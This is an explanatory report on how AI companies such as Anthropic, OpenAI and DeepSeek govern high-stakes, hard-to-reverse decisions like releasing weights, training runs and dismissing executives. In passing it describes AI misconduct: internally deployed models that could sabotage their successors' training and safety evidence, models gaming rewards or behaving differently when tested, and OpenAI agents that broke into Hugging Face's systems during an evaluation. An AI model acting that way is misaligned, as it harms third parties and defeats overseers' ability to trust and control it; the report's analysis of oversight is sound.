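# Procedural safeguards for high-stakes decisions inside AI companies

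## What are procedural safeguards, and which decisions need them?

A procedural safeguard is a rule about how an organisation must make a decision, whatever the outcome. Courts, public agencies and company boards have long followed rules like these, which require them to announce what they are about to decide, hear objections, vote by a fixed threshold and keep minutes. Such rules may also matter a good deal at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because some of the decisions they now make cannot be reversed. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, cannot get them back.

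A substantive rule, in contrast, limits what an organisation may decide. The model release policy published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2026 contains both kinds of rule. DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. At the top tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company may not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable. This rule is substantive because it forbids some releases however many people favour them. From the middle tier upward, an ethics committee of at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams must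 also approve any release of weights, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This rule is procedural because it specifies who must approve a release without limiting what they may decide.

The less exact a substantive rule is, the more depends on procedure. If a rule requires a "sufficient" margin, whoever judges what is sufficient holds much of the power. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has moved towards less exact rules in its safety framework, the published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In the first version, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this version also included procedural commitments, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy.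 The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that the company cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, instead call for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Engineers call a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use a safety case. Developers that rely on such arguments need a procedure for deciding who judges them.

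A company's plan to release a model in March can illustrate the main safeguards. *Notice* means telling the people responsible or affected about the coming decision early enough for them to respond. Safety staff who hear of the plan in January, for example, can still run another test. *Stated reasons* are a written explanation of the decision that addresses the main evidence and objections. A *waiting period* is a fixed minimum time between proposing or approving the release and carrying it out. A *supermajority* is a voting threshold above half, such as four votes on a board of five. Under a *veto rule*, any one of the five can block the release, so approval must be unanimous. The *decision record* preserves the evidence, reasons, votes and dissents, so that someone who was not in the room can later work out why the company went ahead.

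### The decisions, ranked by how far a company can undo them

Procedural safeguards take time and effort, and no company could apply them to every decision. The decisions that may need them are those that have high stakes and are hard to reverse. A decision is irreversible here if nobody can later undo its main effects without unacceptable expense or harm. The table ranks seven kinds of decision that may qualify, from hardest to easiest to undo. The order is fairly secure at both ends but debatable in the middle.

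| Decision | What the company can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | Its own download page | Every copy that others already hold |
| Changing who controls the company | Whatever the new controllers agree to return | Control itself, if they refuse |
| Releasing a model to the public through the company's servers | Access to the model | Harm done and knowledge gained in the meantime |
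| Internal deployment (use by the company's own staff or systems) | Access to the model | Damage that nobody has noticed |
| Dismissing a chief executive or head of safety | The dismissal, if the person will return | Resignations, lost trust and choices made in the interval |
| Starting or continuing a frontier training run (the computation that produces a new top-level model) | The rest of the run | Money and time, and any weights that thieves have copied |
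| Weakening a safety framework | The wording | Steps the company took under the weaker wording |

There is hardly any dispute about the first row. The NTIA, a US government agency, found that developers who publish weights cannot revoke access or moderate how people use the model. Taking the files off a distribution site does not help, because users who have downloaded them can pass them on. Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open weights, grants that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

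Access through a company's servers works differently, because the company keeps the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by an American developer that publishes its models, describes giving access first to a limited group, then to everyone with monitoring, and perhaps finally releasing the weights. In an intermediate stage, customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines. At every stage before releasing the weights, the provider can monitor use, maintain its guardrails and revoke access. DeepSeek likewise assesses weights and hosted services separately, and it tests candidates for open release without the protections that its servers would add.

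However, withdrawing a model does not undo its effects. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If an attacker had obtained that list in the first week of a public release, cutting off access in the second week would have changed little. Public release through servers therefore ranks well above the bottom, even though the company can end it at will.

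Internal deployment can be risky because of what the model may be able to access, even though fewer people can access the model. Anthropic describes AI systems that AI companies use extensively in their own work, and that could therefore manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. It adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. If that is right, a decision that would be irreversible at a company with poor logs can be reversible at one with good monitoring.

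A training run is easier to interrupt. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend). The same day, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic can lift either measure at any time. A completed run, however, leaves a file of weights that someone may steal, and a theft has much the same effect as an unapproved release.

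Safety frameworks come last in the table because a company can quickly restore deleted text. Anthropic's version history and current text (Anthropic, 2026) show nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But a framework governs other decisions, so weakening it can make way for a decision higher in the table. It can also be hard to say what counts as weakening. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. People could reasonably call that change either a relaxation or an improvement, so any special procedure for changes that weaken a framework needs someone to decide which changes those are.

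Changing who controls the company is the most severe case of this problem, because the new controllers make all later decisions, including whether to reverse the change. Unlike publishing weights, a change of control is physically reversible, but the people who would want to reverse it may no longer have the power to do so.

### Who decides, and who is affected

The chief executive usually speaks first on these matters and often makes the final decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or legally required, to hold it back at signs of trouble. Safety staff test the models and assess the risks, and some also have formal authority. At Anthropic, for example, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk assessments jointly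 with the chief executive. The board of directors sits above the executives. In an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect the board, which may delegate a subject such as safety to a small committee of its members. A few companies add outside trustees. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have no financial interest in the company.

These decisions affect staff, users, the public and other companies, who have no vote on them. Some still have power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders". Its main example is OpenAI, where Microsoft and the workforce secured the return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in 2023. The public has no comparable power. Other companies may need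 warning more than a vote, because they have to defend their systems against whatever a new model can do. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview for that reason, which amounts to notice for people outside the company.

### Legitimacy and decision quality

When people say that a company decided badly, they may mean that it had no right to decide as it did, or that it made a poor choice. The first complaint concerns legitimacy, which has two senses. A decision can be legitimate because the right people made it, within their powers and by the rules, or because those who disagree with it still accept it as rightly made. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, staff may reject a decision that the board had the power to make, or accept without protest one that a popular chief executive made while skipping every step of the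 procedure.

Decision quality is how well a choice used the information available when it was made. Following the correct procedure does not guarantee it. Five directors can receive notice, read the reasons, wait thirty days and then vote unanimously for a release despite clear evidence against it in the test results. Anthropic's own framework separates procedure from quality. It calls for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would support the claim that Anthropic followed its rules but would not show whether its decisions were wise.

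A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was good. In an invented example, a careful company's releases cause serious harm one time in a hundred and a careless company's one time in ten, and an observer who can't tell which kind of company this is starts at even odds. After one harmless release, the probability that the company is careful rises from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)), because careless releases also end well nine times in ten. Ten harmless releases raise it to about 72 per cent. Serious harm from the first release would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 50 to 9 per cent, but if the decision to release was irreversible, that evidence would come too late to help.

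People can judge the work behind a decision before they know its outcome. Before it published the weights of its model Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained variants of the model to comply with harmful requests in order to see the worst case. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. An outsider can question the tests, or object that existing open models are too lenient a standard, without waiting to see whether anyone misuses Inkling.

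### False approval, false block and the default

Such a decision can go wrong through a false approval, which lets an unsafe step go ahead, or a false block, which stops a safe one. Arguments about AI safety mostly concern false approvals, but false blocks do harm too. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, of value to businesses, developers and researchers. False blocks can also reduce safety. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how easily users can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights directly. Anthropic also argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and without limits it would excuse almost any release. It applies only where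 rivals really would continue, and Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Let *p* be the probability that a step is unsafe, *L* the loss from a false approval and *B* the loss from a false block. The average loss is *pL* from approving and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking, so approval is the better choice only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If wrongly releasing a model's weights would be 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding them, the company should release them only when *p* is under 1 per cent. If the model instead stays on the company's servers, and the power to withdraw it cuts the loss to nine times *B*, the limit rises to 10 per cent. A company that estimates *p* at 5 per cent in both cases could then reasonably offer access to the model but refuse to publish its weights. Nobody can measure these quantities so exactly, and *B* is uncertain because a company that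 withholds a model today can still release it next year. A false block then causes only a delay, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the company can learn in the meantime.

Any voting rule also needs a default, meaning what happens if a proposal does not win the required approval. The default can decide the result. If three directors on a board of five want to stop a training run and two want to continue, the run stops when continuing requires four votes but goes on when stopping requires four.

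A company can easily make caution the default for a release that has not yet happened. Under DeepSeek's policy, the weights of a top-tier model stay private unless the company has documented the safety margin, so missing evidence is enough to prevent publication. When a training run is under way or a model is already deployed, doing nothing usually means continuing, so a high threshold for intervening protects the riskier course. For a safety framework, the default is to keep the existing text, whether it is good or bad. Requiring a supermajority for every amendment would make protections harder to remove, but it would also have made it harder for Anthropic to adopt its April 2026 change authorising its outside trustees to request external review of its risk reports.

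## What procedures do AI companies follow now?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have published rules on who must do what before a dangerous step goes ahead. At both companies, safety specialists write the analysis, executives usually make the final decision, and the board of directors can step in. The companies differ in how they handle objections and who may change the rules. On paper, a single senior reviewer can stop OpenAI from training a model, but the company's safety advisers cannot stop it from releasing one.

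### Anthropic: one report and two approvers

Anthropic's main procedure applies directly to its Risk Reports and, through them, to decisions about models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of the company's models and explains whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify those dangers. It covers every publicly available model, as well as any model used only by staff that poses a much greater risk of sabotage, or of automating research, than the models in earlier reports.

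Anthropic's specialists first assess the risks and draft a report. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and, based on it, what the company may develop or deploy. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decisions and the internal comments.

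Sending the comments with the report is a useful safeguard because the drafters cannot quietly drop an objection before the executives and trustees see it. But nobody has to answer the objection, so an engineer who thinks the tests missed a dangerous ability may see the report approved without learning why the approvers disagreed. Anthropic's policy also does not say what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Both must approve the report, so a refusal by either presumably blocks it.

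Executives cannot approve a report alone if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to move forward. The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. For example, Anthropic might acknowledge that a model could help attackers but argue that they could get nearly the same help from a rival's product. If Anthropic also judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, the report must compare rivals' models and protections with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

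The extra check makes sense here, since a company under commercial pressure will find this argument attractive. But the policy does not name anyone to decide whether the argument played a "major" role. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a general power to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose authority the rule limits may also decide when it applies. The board and the Trust would still receive the report afterwards and could object to that interpretation.

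Between Risk Reports, Anthropic follows a shorter process in which the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For internal deployment, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. If staff begin using a model on 1 March and the company reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after they began using it. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company made decisions between reports and whether they still look reasonable. This review can correct a mistake that someone has noticed, but it offers little protection against undetected sabotage.

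### Outside review and access to Anthropic's full reports

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

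Anthropic's reviewers need relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and neither their organisation nor the people who carry out the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Family members and romantic partners of Anthropic staff cannot serve. Anthropic consults the board about the choice of reviewers, but the Trust must approve it. Reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and they may publish criticism of Anthropic if they do not disclose confidential information.

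The timing of the external review is weaker, because for now reviewers are better placed to influence the next decision than the one they are reviewing. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could arrive 37 days after the directors and trustees first saw the report, and the chief executive and the officer have usually approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

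At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the unredacted text. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. These reasons are plausible, since leaks are more likely when more people see the full text. But Anthropic also relies on employees to notice if the public version is misleading, and fewer people can do that when fewer see the full text. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200.

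Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names, and they can choose who receives the report. At least one of the available recipients is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer, at least one must be a board member. The company has to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all such reports. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Because these channels only cover breaches, an employee who believes that the company followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion has to rely on the internal comments or speak publicly, which Anthropic promises not to prevent through non-disparagement agreements.

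### OpenAI: advisers recommend and the chief executive decides

Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company runs automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The two thresholds are "High", for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical", for models that open up a new route.

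If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate protections before deploying it. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could cause severe harm, what protections would prevent this, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, request more tests, or find the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate protections during development.

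The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its view. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and selects its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, so a recommendation can reflect the chair's view even if most members disagree. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, but the framework does not require a record of how individual members would have voted.

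The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course, but executives do not have to wait for the committee before acting. Under the framework, releasing a model's weights may call for a new assessment, but reversing the decision would do little once the weights are published. To prevent such a release, the committee would have to learn of the plan and act beforehand, and the framework does not guarantee that it would do either.

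OpenAI also has rules for the argument that rivals already pose the same danger. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These rules mainly limit what OpenAI may decide, while Anthropic's bring more people into the decision. Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's compliance by comparing its protections with the other developer's. The strength of Anthropic's rule depends on how independently its directors and trustees judge the case.

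OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union, supplements this process. It rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Recording these conditions along with the reasons is valuable. For example, if OpenAI approved a model because no one had found a reliable way around its filters, the record would show that OpenAI should review the approval once someone finds one.

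OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the company applied the framework to Astra, a model that it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This finding raised a problem for the framework, because OpenAI had written there that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level.

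### OpenAI's rules for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much more demanding procedure for frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

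The documentation has to cover three subjects, which 卜 describes in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The first is how the training team keeps the model from learning bad behaviour. The team checks its data with both software and human reviewers, fixes flawed tasks that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. The second is containment. Security testers must keep trying to break the barriers around the environment in which the model runs. The third is monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

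Once the team has written its safety case, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument, independently assess the risk and write a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run is personally accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, which counts in performance reviews.

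OpenAI's procedure goes further than Anthropic's in two ways. Anthropic invites criticism, but OpenAI assigns a particular person to criticise, who has to produce a criticism even if everyone else is content. OpenAI also requires the team to reply. Neither step guarantees a good argument, since the critic may be too junior to press a point or too busy to find one, and the team may answer a serious objection weakly. But the senior reviewers will have a specific objection and a specific answer to compare.

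The veto matters even more because a training run tends to continue unless someone intervenes. The September procedure requires colleagues who want to continue a run to persuade the head of safety, who under an ordinary majority rule would have to persuade them to stop it. 卜 does not mention any protection for a reviewer who uses the veto, and a reviewer who fears losing their job is less likely to use it.

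Several rules keep the safety case open to challenge after approval. OpenAI must store the records of its AI agents' activity in training, tests and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. The Safety and Security Committee must be able to see the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every run the problem affects. After a serious incident, investigators run experiments to find the cause, employees can ask for the original records, and the company publishes the findings once the investigation ends.

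Under these rules, an objection from the head of safety alone stops a training run, but the chief executive can release a model over the objection of the whole Safety Advisory Group, as long as the chief executive judges the remaining risk acceptable and the board does not intervene. This is odd, because a training run is easier to undo than a public release. Strict rules for training could be justified because a model may already be dangerous at that stage, before anyone has tested it properly. But the months of tests before a release do not justify looser rules for release. The September rules are also newer, and OpenAI presented them as initial guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to revise.

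### Review gates and outside assessors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment may be the more important addition, because a company can otherwise easily let its own staff start using a promising model without anyone formally approving it.

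OpenAI also made it faster to stop a model. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither measure is a decision procedure, but a reviewer's veto on a run in progress would be of limited use if engineers needed a day to carry it out.

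The same week, OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover how the parties agree on the scope of the work and resolve disputes, and how assessors talk to employees, disclose conflicts of interest and publish their findings. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but the pilot "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Clear protocols also protect the staff who deal with assessors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and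 Balesni recall working with outside investigators while the company was still developing its policies.

### Other developers and comparisons of their frameworks

Google DeepMind has standing councils approve its response plans. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that calls for action, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve the company's plan for responding. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 wording, which lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. A council can involve people from outside the team that built the model. But the wording joins the three names with "and/or", so Google DeepMind can decide case by case which and how many of them must approve.

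DeepSeek's ethics committee is a clearer example of group approval, but its caution depends heavily on its voting rule. In a committee of seven, four members could approve releasing model weights by simple majority, but a veto rule would let a single member from the legal or safety team block the release.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relies more on numbers. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, xAI and a smaller developer called Magic stand out for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, meaning standard tests with numerical scores. A fixed pass mark leaves executives less room to explain away a bad result than a general judgement about risk does. It also moves the most important choice to an earlier point, when someone selects the test and the mark. A company that can replace either one without notice or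 reasons has kept most of its discretion.

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, define capability thresholds. Eleven have measures to protect model weights from theft, and all twelve have measures to limit harm from deployed models. These counts show whether a policy includes an element, but not who at the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, or what happens if the safety staff disagree.

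When METR compared three policies for an earlier edition, it found few firm commitments on governance. It reported that all three stated an intention to explore ways of holding the company to account, such as oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced some of those intentions with named people and steps. Both companies have an internal review, an executive who decides and a board that oversees, so a count of elements would miss much of the difference between them. The table therefore compares them by safeguard. "None stated" means that the company's documents set no such rule or, for training runs, that 卜's account of the guidelines mentions none.

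| Safeguard | Anthropic: Risk Reports | OpenAI: releases | OpenAI: frontier training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Board and Trust hear promptly after approval; none stated beforehand in ordinary cases | Advisory group receives test results before deployment; no advance notice to the board stated | Senior leaders review the case before the run starts or continues; no minimum period stated |
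| Stated reasons | Public explanation of risks and benefits, with redactions disclosed | Recorded justification; published reasoning for major deployments | Safety documentation, plus a reply to the dissent report |
| Waiting period | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Voting rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk is central; no voting thresholds stated | Chief executive or delegate decides; board may reverse | Each senior reviewer has a veto |
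| Dissent | Comments go to the approvers, board and Trust; no duty to reply stated | Advisory group may object but cannot block; staff may report violations | Someone from another team must write a dissent report |
| Records | Full report to at least 200 staff; no record of votes stated | Advisory group's decision and reasoning; staff may request a summary | Unalterable logs of AI activity; no record of votes stated |

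The row for waiting periods is the emptiest. Both companies set deadlines, but most of these periods begin after the decision. Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model that is already in use, and its external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that executives have usually already approved. OpenAI has 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and the reasons for them. These deadlines help outsiders find out what a company did, but they don't give anyone time to object before it acts.

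At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the main safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Because the board only has to consult the Trust, it could remove the Trust's power to approve reports that rest on marginal risk, even if every trustee objected. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. As with its other recommendations, the chief executive then decides unless the board steps in, and so can rewrite the rules that govern the chief executive's own decisions.

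## What happened when procedures were missing or under strain?

Three episodes between 2023 and 2026 tested how OpenAI and Anthropic make decisions under pressure. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive with hardly any procedure and reinstated him four days later. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents attacked another company, critics argued that a written rule required OpenAI to stop developing its models. Earlier that year, Anthropic had rewritten a similar rule of its own, dropping its promise to stop.

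### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. Altman and Brockman were two of the six directors, and the other four made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The only public reason they gave was that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned from the company soon afterwards.

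The directors added almost nothing over the next day, so employees heard the fullest explanation from someone who had not taken part in the decision. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* reproduces a memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that executives had spoken to the board several times to learn its reasons. He said the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and that he shared employees' concerns about the process.

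Nearly all of the company's roughly 800 employees then signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024). Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal, signed too. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, which gave employees somewhere to go if the board refused. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

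The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the former board had acted on "an abridged timeframe" and had not notified key stakeholders in advance, made a full inquiry, or given Altman an opportunity to address its concerns.

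Other findings favoured the former directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal was not warranted, which is a stronger claim, because conduct may justify a dismissal without requiring it.

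The review has an obvious weakness, because the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and they published only a summary. Even so, the former directors have not disputed that they acted quickly and in secret, though they do dispute that they had a better option.

The decision was legitimate in that the right people made it within their powers, but hardly anyone at the company accepted it. A higher voting threshold would probably not have helped. All four directors whose own positions were not at issue agreed, which would have satisfied a two-thirds rule on the full board, or even a rule allowing any one of the four to block the decision. But nothing in the process tested that agreement. According to WilmerHale, the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.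 A few private conversations with senior staff or Microsoft might have corrected that forecast.

### The case for secrecy

The former directors had a serious reason to avoid those conversations, which Toner explained in a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. By her account, Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. They concluded that if he suspected their plan, he would do everything he could to undermine the board before it could act, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

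Sutskever gave similar evidence in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

The directors' argument challenges the usual case for notice, which assumes that the person who receives it will respond with evidence. A chief executive can also respond with pressure, because he controls much of what directors hear and has power over witnesses' careers. The board had complained that it could not rely on what Altman told it, so it had reason to doubt the value of his reply. Publishing the evidence could also have exposed the people who supplied it. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, the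 chief technology officer, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Later events also support the directors' prediction about Altman's influence. His supporters reversed his dismissal in only four days, and with a week's warning they might have prevented the vote.

However, directors who feared that Altman would mobilise his supporters should have prepared for that to happen after the announcement. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Once Altman knew, the need for surprise could no longer justify the board's failure to explain itself to employees, although the need to protect witnesses could justify leaving out some details.

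The board might have kept the advantage of surprise and still given Altman a hearing. It could have suspended him without warning, announced an inquiry with a fixed end date, and heard his answer before deciding whether to dismiss him. Altman could have rallied the staff during a suspension too, but the board would have been asking employees to wait for an inquiry, which is easier to accept than a final, unexplained decision.

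### OpenAI's rule for halting development, July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several specialists thought OpenAI's own policy now required it to halt development.

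The rule they had in mind is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

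Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, based on a plain reading of the text, because the agents had worked independently over a weekend and tried several lines of attack. But he thought this was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents exploited covered "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not reach the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

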